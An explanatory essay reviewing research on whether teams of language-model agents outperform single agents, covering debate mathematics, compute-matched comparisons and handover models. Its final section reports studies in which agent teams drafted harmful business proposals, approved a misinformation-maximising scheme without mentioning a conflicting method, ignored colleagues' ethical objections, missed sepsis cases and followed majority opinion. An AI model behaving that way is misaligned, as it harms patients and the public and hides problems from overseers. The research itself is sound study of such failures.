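A group of the best individual agents may not be the best group. Hong and Page published a theorem to this effect in 2004, which Page later summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem is about agents searching for the best of a fixed set of solutions. Each agent starts from one solution and moves to better ones until it can't find any. Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the previous agent stopped. Suppose there are four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two agents, P and Q.

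| Start | P stops at | Q stops at | P and Q in turn stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | A | D |
| B | B | D | D |
| C | D | C | D |
| D | D | D | D |
| Average value | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |

P is the better agent on its own, but Q is the more useful partner, because a second copy of P also gets stuck at B and so adds nothing.

Hong and Page assume that no agent ever makes a solution worse, or improves it further by running again immediately. They also assume that no agent finds the best solution from every starting point, but that wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, another in the pool can improve on it. Finally, they assume that one agent is better on average than any other. They state that under these conditions there are numbers N and N₁ such that N₁ randomly drawn agents will outperform the best N₁ of N randomly drawn agents.

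In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this result as trivial despite its technical presentation. Thompson takes a pool of six agents and draws fifty by rolling a die, so the same agent can come up many times. The fifty will almost certainly include all six agents, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Thompson then draws 10,000 and keeps the best fifty. These will almost certainly all be copies of the single best agent, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins only because it includes every agent in the pool, while the "best" group includes just one.

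Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions can have equal value, an agent may move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group can get stuck. Requiring all values to differ fixes this. *Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) extends the criticism and proves simple versions of the theorem that need no probability.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not depend on the theorem. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a ring. Each agent looked ahead for better solutions using an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. Ten agents chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better together than the ten best individual agents. Thompson reproduced this result but denied that diversity explained it. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median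 of 200 random groups.

That measure is crude, which limits what Thompson's test can show. It counts the positions in which two lists differ, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they use the same steps. The test shows that more diversity of this kind does not help, but it does not rule out Page's preferred explanation in *Making the Difference*, that groups gain by combining different problem-solving tools.

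Thompson objected that an employer can't hire fifty clones of one applicant. This objection is weaker for software, since developers do run many copies of one model. But copies of a language model usually choose their words partly at random, so a second copy can succeed where the first failed. The theorem's assumption about copies therefore doesn't quite hold for language models either.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that Krause and colleagues tested the prediction twice with the same participants. It held when the participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar but failed when they worked on an abstract statistical problem. According to Woolley's review, groups whose members had moderately different styles of thinking did best, while very diverse groups had trouble agreeing on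 a strategy, a difficulty the theorem leaves out.

The most doubtful assumption for language-model agents is that no agent ever makes a solution worse. It implies that every agent can recognise a better solution, so the group never loses a right answer. But the group did lose some right answers when the models voted on Colombian law.

### When discussion lowers accuracy

Agents that can talk each other out of wrong answers can also talk each other out of right ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out when the losses exceed the gains. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, the expected share afterwards is

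p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = p + a − (a + b)p.

The change is therefore a − (a + b)p, which is negative once

p > a / (a + b).

Groups with abler members have more right answers to lose in discussion and fewer wrong ones to correct. If a round of discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and overturns 10% of right ones (b = 0.1), the threshold above which discussion lowers accuracy is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. Members who start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, because they gain 12 percentage points from corrected answers and lose 6 from overturned ones. Members who start at 80% fall to 78%.

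More rounds do not help the abler group. Each round multiplies a group's distance from the threshold by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 here. Over the next two rounds, the weaker group rises from 66% to 69.6% and then 71.8%, while the stronger group falls from 78% to 76.8% and then 76.1%. Both approach 75%, so if the discussion goes on long enough, the members' initial accuracy makes almost no difference. An engineer could then improve the group only by making its members better at correcting errors or harder to mislead. Halving b to 0.05, for example, would raise the threshold to about 86%.

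This depends on a and b staying fixed no matter how many of an agent's colleagues are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion. Suppose instead that each agent hears one randomly chosen colleague from a large group. A wrong agent that hears a right answer adopts it with probability s, and a right agent that hears a wrong answer adopts it with probability t. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − p)ps − p(1 − p)t = p(1 − p)(s − t).

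There is now no threshold, so discussion helps groups at every level of ability if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and harms them all if right answers are less persuasive. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.3, members who start at 80% rise to about 83%. Discussion therefore need not harm an able group, provided its members respond to good reasons and not just to disagreement.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments give some reason to doubt that small language models do this. Five copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 debated difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. By the end, all five chose the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions. When the same model answered five times independently, all five answers were wrong and identical on only 2.4%.

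Another experiment used a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which a group has to choose among four candidates. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six further criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them, so the group had to combine its information. A single copy of the model that saw everything chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies that had to debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

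The group's task was harder, and debating still did better than voting without discussion, which scored 7.7%. But the logs show that the agents rarely pooled all they knew; every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the puzzles. About 79% of the opening answers named the wrong candidate. An agent that named the wrong candidate changed its answer only 4% of the time when the other four agents had named the same one, but 63% of the time when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced their messages with messages about other puzzles.

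A stronger reasoner did no better in a smaller follow-up. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all 50 puzzles when it had the full evidence and none when the evidence was split. In the split puzzles, 94% of its output was private reasoning that the other agents could not read. Both models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, which may share information more readily, but a test that gives one agent all the evidence would not show whether they do.

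## Does a team of AI agents beat one agent with the same resources?

Five agents that debate a question for three rounds make fifteen calls to a language model, while one agent that answers once makes a single call. If the debate produces better answers, the agents may have learned from each other, or they may have benefited from the extra computation. One agent can also use extra computation, either by thinking for longer or by self-consistency, which means answering the question many times and keeping the most common answer. Comparing a team with one agent that answers once therefore can't show whether teamwork helped.

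### Separating teamwork from extra computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a team's gain into two parts. Let f be the best accuracy the same model could reach on the team's budget if its separate attempts never saw one another. Then

team − one answer = (team − f) + (f − one answer).

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of extra computation. Nobody can measure f exactly, because there are endless ways to use a budget, so researchers estimate it with the best method they have tried that involves no communication. As long as that method uses no more resources than the team, the estimate can overstate the effect of coordination but not understate it, since the true f may be higher.

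A 2025 study by Choi and colleagues measured the effect of extra answers separately from the effect of debate. On average across 14 combinations of model and test, one agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents' opening answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, they were right only 71.5% of the time. The extra answers added nearly 8 percentage points, and the discussion then lost about 3 of them, leaving a net gain of 4.5.

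The vote used less compute than the debate, which began with the same five answers and then continued. This makes the result more convincing, because matching the team without communication, using no more compute, is enough to show that coordination does not help. A team would have to beat a method with at least as much compute to show that coordination helps.

Debates are more expensive than the number of agents suggests, because each agent also has to read what the others wrote. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round. Let r be the share of tokens in one independent answer that the model writes rather than reads. The debate then uses as many tokens as

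KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, that is 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.5 = 35. A fair opponent for the five debaters would be a vote among 35 independent answers, not among five.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made this kind of comparison for the debates in which five copies of Llama 3.1 sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. On the 250 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, debate was right 56.7% of the time and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers was right 58.1% of the time and used only about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. In another team design, mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer independently, and a further call reads all the answers and combines them. This design scored 7 points below voting with the same number of tokens, a difference too large to put down to chance.

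Besides tokens, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists reasoning tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers and the use of outside tools as resources. No experiment can match all six at once, so a study's result may depend on which ones it matches.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reviewed nine published studies, covering 516 team configurations, and grouped their comparisons by what the single agent was allowed to do.

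| What the single agent could do | Comparisons | Team's average accuracy minus the single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Answer several times and combine the answers, with no check that costs were equal | 360 | −5.1 points |
| Use the same amount of a stated resource | 114 | −1.2 points |

Teams did worse on average in every row. Each row covers a different mixture of studies, so the smaller loss in the last row does not show that matching budgets helps teams. A better test is to compare the same team against different single-agent opponents. In 123 cases a team beat one agent that answered once, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the agent could answer several times.

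In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse on average than a single agent that could sample or had a matched budget. In one of those eight, the gap was only 0.7 points, and teams come out slightly ahead if we exclude a team design that closely resembles one agent working in stages. In the ninth study, which compared methods using similar amounts of computation, teams did better by 2 points.

The audit is good evidence that many reported gains from teamwork come from using more computation. It can't show how often teams help in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not choose the studies at random. Six of the nine were sceptical re-examinations of earlier claims, and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Most of the comparisons also involve questions that one model can answer from a short prompt, so there is little work to divide.

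### Financial analysis and Minecraft recipes

Teams and single agents differ much more on tasks with many steps, where teams sometimes do better and sometimes worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that studied reasoning traces, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of such tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2026 as "Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration". The latest preprint covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design.

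Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and their outputs are joined without checking. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. The members of a decentralised team debate directly, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchanges between members. The table shows one agent's average success rate and how far the best and worst teams were above or below it, as a percentage of that rate.

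| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On financial analysis, for example, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On the sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer terminal, one agent scored 34.4%, an independent team did 2% better, and a centralised team did 19% worse. Across all the results, teams made almost no difference on average (−0.3%).

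Records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. A single agent analysing a merger searched the news, then the company's filings, then a series of other sources, but its research was too narrow. In the team, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered filings and a third covered the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three needed the others' results to start.

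Planning in Minecraft, a game about building with blocks, does not divide among agents this way. A single agent made a wall from a stone called diorite by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks in the crafting grid. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third had any real work to do, and the agents' messages to each other used up part of a fixed budget.

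Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results. It suggests that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, because a more capable agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, while coordination still uses resources. But the results from the six task sets follow this pattern only loosely. On office work, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, a decentralised team still did slightly better. On terminal tasks, where a single agent was well below 45%, a centralised team did much worse.

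The threshold is also less certain than a single number suggests. Kim and colleagues calculate it from two coefficients in their model, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents by itself, could easily be zero (p = 0.49). They call the saturation effect, in which extra agents help less as one agent improves, their most robust finding, but its coefficient does not hold up when they allow for having only six task sets. The coefficient that holds up best in that check shows that scores are higher on tasks that one agent does well.

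The full model explains about 37% of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues did not use to fit it. A simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so their detailed measures of coordination add little. The full model ranks designs better than it predicts scores, and it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-back configurations.

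The software and terminal results use only 20 tasks for each configuration, so each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Kim and colleagues also describe the matched budget inconsistently, as an equal maximum number of steps in one place and as equal reasoning tokens in another. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. More capable models will score above 45% on more of these tasks, which should make teams less useful there. But people also give more capable models harder work, so the 45% threshold does not imply that teams will become useless.

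Larger teams had to split the same budget among more members, and their coordination overhead grew faster than the team did. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team needed 44. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. Advocates of building the individual first worry about this overhead.

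### Why messages cannot add information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win. Suppose the full context contains everything anyone knows about a question. The members of a team read parts of it and write messages, and the last member uses the messages to produce an answer. An agent with the full context could write the same messages and use them as the last member does, so it can always match the team. It can sometimes do better by using details that the messages left out.

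In information theory, this is an instance of the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages written from it. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, suppose the context contains three clues to a crime with eight suspects, and each clue halves the list. An agent with all three clues is left with one suspect. If a message leaves out one clue, its reader is left with two suspects and can do no better than a coin toss between them.

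The argument is valid, but it assumes that the single agent has everything the team has. Some facts are useful only in combination. If three agents each see one coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd, they need all three observations to know the answer, and any two tell them nothing about it. The inequality means only that one agent who saw all three coins would do at least as well as the team. It gives no reason to avoid communicating when no agent can see all the coins.

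The argument also concerns the best possible use of the information, but a real model may have every clue and still fail to work out the answer. More computation can help it even without new information, and debate is one way to use that computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that theory therefore can't settle whether debate or voting is better with the same resources, so someone has to test it.

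Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a person, then their birthplace, then something about that town. They used four models, two test sets and five team designs, and limited the total thinking tokens each system could use. In the sequential team, which is the closest match to a single agent, a planner divides the question into steps, agents work through them one after another, and a final agent writes the answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both test sets.

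| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A single agent scored far below the teams at 100 tokens, a limit so low that Tran and Kiela say neither approach produced useful reasoning. At every higher limit, the single agent scored higher on average, although debate had nearly caught up by 5,000 tokens. Some models were exceptions. On the harder test set, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 5,000 tokens scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% alone. The single agent may have scored lower partly because it stopped early. It reached 45.5% when the prompt told it to consider several interpretations before answering.

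The resources were also not matched exactly. Tran and Kiela limited how many thinking tokens each system could use, but single agents generally used much less than teams, which makes the single agents' results more impressive. With the Gemini models, however, the researchers could only estimate how many thinking tokens each system used.

One agent and a team often succeeded on different questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on 1,175 of the harder questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the sequential team were both right on 265, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning. This breadth sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also made the team drift away from the question, and overall it did more harm than good.

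Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when an agent can't make good use of its context, by damaging the text before giving it to Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. The single agent still led when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. When they deleted tokens, however, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level, and when they added irrelevant sentences, it stayed ahead throughout. Random damage is a crude substitute for what happens in practice, where the text is intact but too long.

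### A ledger that gets too long

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the example of an agent working through a ledger one transaction at a time. The agent's context starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 400 with each transaction, and the longer the context, the more likely the agent is to make a mistake. A chain of agents keeps the context short by starting a new agent every few transactions. Each new agent works from a 300-token summary, and each handover loses some information.

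They measure unreliability as a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success, because losses add up over a series of steps. In the example, the loss on each transaction is

0.002 + 0.000005 × (tokens in context),

and each handover adds 0.02, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%. An agent that has just started makes a mistake on about 1% of transactions. A single agent that never hands over makes one on about 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth.

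After L transactions, the single agent's total loss is 0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1). For 20 transactions this is 0.56, so its chance of finishing without a mistake is e^(−0.56), or 57%. In a chain where each agent handles five transactions, the first agent's loss is 0.065 and each later agent's is 0.0925, including the handover. Four agents can therefore handle the same 20 transactions with a total loss of 0.3425 and a 71% chance of finishing without a mistake. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and for a chain that hands over after every transaction.

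| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions | New agent every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

The single agent is best for short ledgers. The chain of five-transaction agents overtakes it at eight transactions, and its advantage becomes very large on long ledgers, because the single agent's loss grows with the square of the length while the chain's grows in proportion to the length. Handing over too often removes much of this advantage. Anchan and Sen show that for long tasks the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/d), where h is the loss at each handover and d is the extra loss that each further step brings. With h = 0.02 and d = 0.002, that is about 4.5 steps.

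If mistakes did not become more common as the context grew, every handover would only hurt performance, and one agent would be best at any length. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about how well an agent uses a long context.

Anchan and Sen chose plausible numbers for the example, then ran a real version with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. Some transactions released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment, identifying it only by a reference number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handover note. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000.

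They used this curve and a separate measurement of the handover loss to predict how often each system would finish a whole ledger, then compared the predictions with runs on 100 ledgers of each length.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Chain: predicted | Chain: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

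These figures exclude percentage fees, because a fee calculated correctly from a wrong balance still counts as wrong. The chain also got the final balance right more often at all three lengths, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%.

The two systems had equal token allowances for each transaction, but handover notes did not count toward the chain's. At 20 transactions the chain wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, so the budgets were not fully matched when it won. At 100 transactions both wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read ten times as much as the chain because it reread its growing record at every step. On long ledgers, the chain was therefore more accurate and processed fewer tokens.

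The predictions match the results closely, but Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete. Their estimate of the handover loss is also so uncertain that the true loss could be zero. They predicted that the chain would start to do better at about 10 transactions, but they did not test any ledger that short. A stronger model could probably handle longer ledgers before a handover was needed.

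Longer input does not always make a model less accurate. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got about 6% of the problems wrong whether the text was long or absent. But as the text grew longer, the model more often omitted a line that an instruction at the top required in the answer. At the greatest length, it left the line out a quarter of the time. A program that needed the line would have counted those answers as failures.

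The benefit of the chain comes from fresh contexts, which an engineer can get without a second agent. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that writes itself a note, clears its context and continues from the note is identical to a chain. Advocates of building the individual first could reasonably count this as improving the individual. But the handover problem remains, which is why Cognition trained a model to compress its agent's record.

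### Teams that did better

Agents that divide work into very small pieces can do things that one long-running agent cannot. Anchan and Sen describe a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs, in a million steps without an error. At each step, agents with a fresh context voted on the next move until one option was far enough ahead.

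Such a long task requires almost perfect reliability. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million steps will all succeed only about 37% of the time. Handovers have to be just as reliable. If each one added even a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, a million of them would leave practically no chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem because the position of the disks completely describes the puzzle, so they could pass on everything the next agent needed. Few tasks can be described so completely. A half-written program or a merger analysis depends on reasons and assumptions that are hard to fit in a short message.

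How engineers divide the work also matters. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), Anchan and Sen compared self-consistency, which means answering several times and combining the answers, with six systems that design teams of agents automatically. They report that self-consistency beat these systems almost everywhere, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the automatically designed teams did little more than self-consistency does.

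A team designed by experts did far better on a task made to suit teams, which was to follow several investors' transactions through long tables of prices. The experts gave each investor separate agents for finding the relevant figures and for calculating, and ordinary software directed the work. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0% with self-consistency to 96.5% with the expert design, while the cost rose only 16%, from about $478 to $555. The automatic systems improved the score by at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much as self-consistency.

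Some of that gain may not come from teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the comparison as one in which the two sides had different tools, so one agent with the same software might have closed part of the gap. The experts had also worked out how to divide the problem, which is a large part of solving it. The design helped only models that were already capable. It raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o only from 22.1% to 22.6%. If an agent often fails even with a short, clear assignment, giving it fresh contexts won't help much.

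Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for teams on ordinary questions in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and compared methods by estimated running time. The model scored 64.3% when it answered each question once. With up to about 20 times as much computation, self-consistency reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In the highest-scoring mixture-of-agents setup, five copies of the model answered each question and rewrote their answers twice after reading everyone's, and then a final call combined them.

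The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over self-consistency are small, since each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Wunderlich and colleagues also tried many combinations of team size and number of rounds and reported the best. Picking the highest of many uncertain scores tends to favour the method with the most settings. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the pattern is more convincing than any single comparison, because similar settings gave similar results and mixture-of-agents also did well on a second test and with a smaller model.

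Their result for mixture-of-agents disagrees with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's, where it scored 7 points below voting on the same test. The models and designs differed, but part of the disagreement may come from which resource each study held equal. Members of a team use many tokens reading one another's answers. A model can read a long text at once but has to write one token at a time, so reading adds much more to the token count than to the running time. A team can therefore look inefficient when resources are measured in tokens but efficient when they are measured in seconds.

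In the same experiments, using a better model helped more than any arrangement of a weaker one. No team of 8-billion-parameter models reached 53%, while a 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% with a single answer and used less computation than the largest of those teams. In mixed teams, the strength of the members that did most of the work mattered most. Teams scored 69.6% when a small model combined the answers of large models, but 52.9% when a large model combined the answers of small ones. Kim and colleagues found the same on web research, where strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Both results support improving the individual agents before making the way they work together more elaborate.

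### Paying for speed and a second opinion

Companies that run agent teams do not necessarily want the most accuracy per token. Tran and Kiela report that Anthropic, which built a multi-agent research system, attributes much of the apparent advantage of teams to the extra computation they use. This extra computation weakens a scientific comparison, but it may not bother a customer who is willing to pay for it. A single agent does not always benefit from more computation. In Tran and Kiela's tests, accuracy hardly rose after the first 1,000 or 2,000 thinking tokens, and in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments, the gains from self-consistency levelled off at about ten answers.

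A team can also finish sooner. Three agents that read three sets of company filings at the same time may use more tokens in total than one agent reading them in turn, but the customer waits less. Kim and colleagues suggest that some users will accept this when a quick response matters more than cost. Epoch AI predicts that developers will use teams more on long tasks for the same reason.

The designs Cognition adopted for its programming agent in 2026 fit these results fairly well. Its manager agent should help when the parts of a job are as separate as the sets of filings were, and its reviewer benefits from a fresh context, as each new agent in the ledger chain did.

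## Does good behaviour in one agent carry over to a group?

The prudential argument for building the individual first rests on the hope that a society of safe agents will also be safe. If that is right, developers could train one model to be honest and refuse harmful requests, test it with one user, and rely on the results in every group the model joined. In the public goods game, faithful agents can do badly together when their owners want different things. But the hope might still hold in the easier case where all the agents work for the same client.

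### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested the easier case by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In every task, business success conflicted with the behaviour that Anthropic trains Claude to show.

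In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based the scenarios on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. One client was a regional bank that wanted a bigger market and higher profits. The US government had accused Countrywide Financial of pursuing the same goals through discriminatory lending. Each team had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing, so role-play alone should not explain a difference between it and the teams.

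A language model graded the proposals. The business score used six criteria from consulting competitions, such as innovation and cost savings. The ethics score used eight criteria adapted from the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, such as dignity and non-discrimination. A low ethics score therefore means the agents departed from their developer's standard.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved each other's changes. The first program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The second had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored both programs by running them,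 and based the ethics scores on how much misinformation the first recommended and how many sepsis cases the second missed.

The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude Opus.

| Tasks | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
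| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. In the consultancy, both differences were about half the scale.

Part of the consultancy gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. They also worried that the grader might reward cautious wording, so they asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. The crowdworkers gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, a gap smaller than the grader's but still large. Their ratings show agreement with ordinary moral judgement but don't establish whether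 experts would agree.

### How the teams lost sight of the harm

Shen and colleagues read the agents' records and found two causes. One was the division of labour. A manager split the job into subtasks, and constraints the manager left out of the subtasks tended to disappear. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those who made financial projections or searched the web did not consider them. Single agents saw the whole problem and always reasoned about ethics. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Of the 50 teams, 37 relied on a language model without such safeguards.

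The other cause was that agents who noticed a problem failed to correct the rest. When some consultants objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal often left the objections out. In one software team, a coder devised a scheme that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the scheme without mentioning the conflict.

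Neither cause requires any agent to have bad aims. Like the two box-pushing robots, the narrow specialists each saw too little of the job to judge what their own part would lead to. Reading records can show that both causes were present, but not how much of the gap they produced.

### Do better models close the gap?

The results for Opus 4.5 give some support to the original hope. In the consultancy and on the sepsis task, the newer model almost eliminated the gap. On the news task, it made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained.

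Results for OpenAI's models were less clear. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams, because its single agents also had low ethics scores. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format, so their results provide little evidence about whether good behaviour carries over to a group. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists for some models in some realistic tasks, and their evidence supports this.

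Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated the software tasks with newer Claude models. Four of these researchers had also worked on the first study. This time the sepsis task had two explicit goals, which were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 cases would cost at least

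27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500,

or $1,445 per patient. Keeping to the budget would allow treatment for only 14 patients, so at least half the cases would go untreated. The agents had to give up one goal or compromise on both.

The basic team had a project manager and eight coders, and the coders could not message each other. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did, and the table shows the difference in percentage points.

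| Model | Team's shortfall |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap here but the smallest on another task. So the sepsis gap nearly disappearing with Opus 4.5 was not the start of a trend. The two studies organised their teams differently, though, and their figures are not directly comparable. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

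To study the causes, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read each agent's record and note whether anyone had tested the finished program and how the agents responded to any harm they found. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole program. When they did see harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders at emergencies. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that it accounts for a substantial part of the gap.

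They add that keeping to an assignment can be sensible, because an agent that acts on its own initiative outside its role can also cause harm. This complicates the case for perfecting the individual first. Developers have good reasons to train an agent to respect the limits of its task, but in a team of such agents, a danger that falls between two tasks may be no agent's responsibility.

### Following the majority

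Agents may also give up a position because most of the others hold a different one. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put 50 copies of a language model in a group and assigned each copy one of two opinions. At each step, they picked one copy at random, showed it everyone else's opinions and asked which opinion it would support. The copy had no memory of earlier steps and was shown no arguments. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, which ranged from cats or dogs to opposing views on immigration.

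Let m be the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B. The chance that an agent chooses A closely followed

½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 95% of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time. That is less than the 5% who support A now, so B keeps its majority even though every agent slightly prefers A. With a stronger preference for A, such as an h of 0.4, an agent in the same position chooses A 12% of the time, so support for A grows and A eventually becomes the majority choice.

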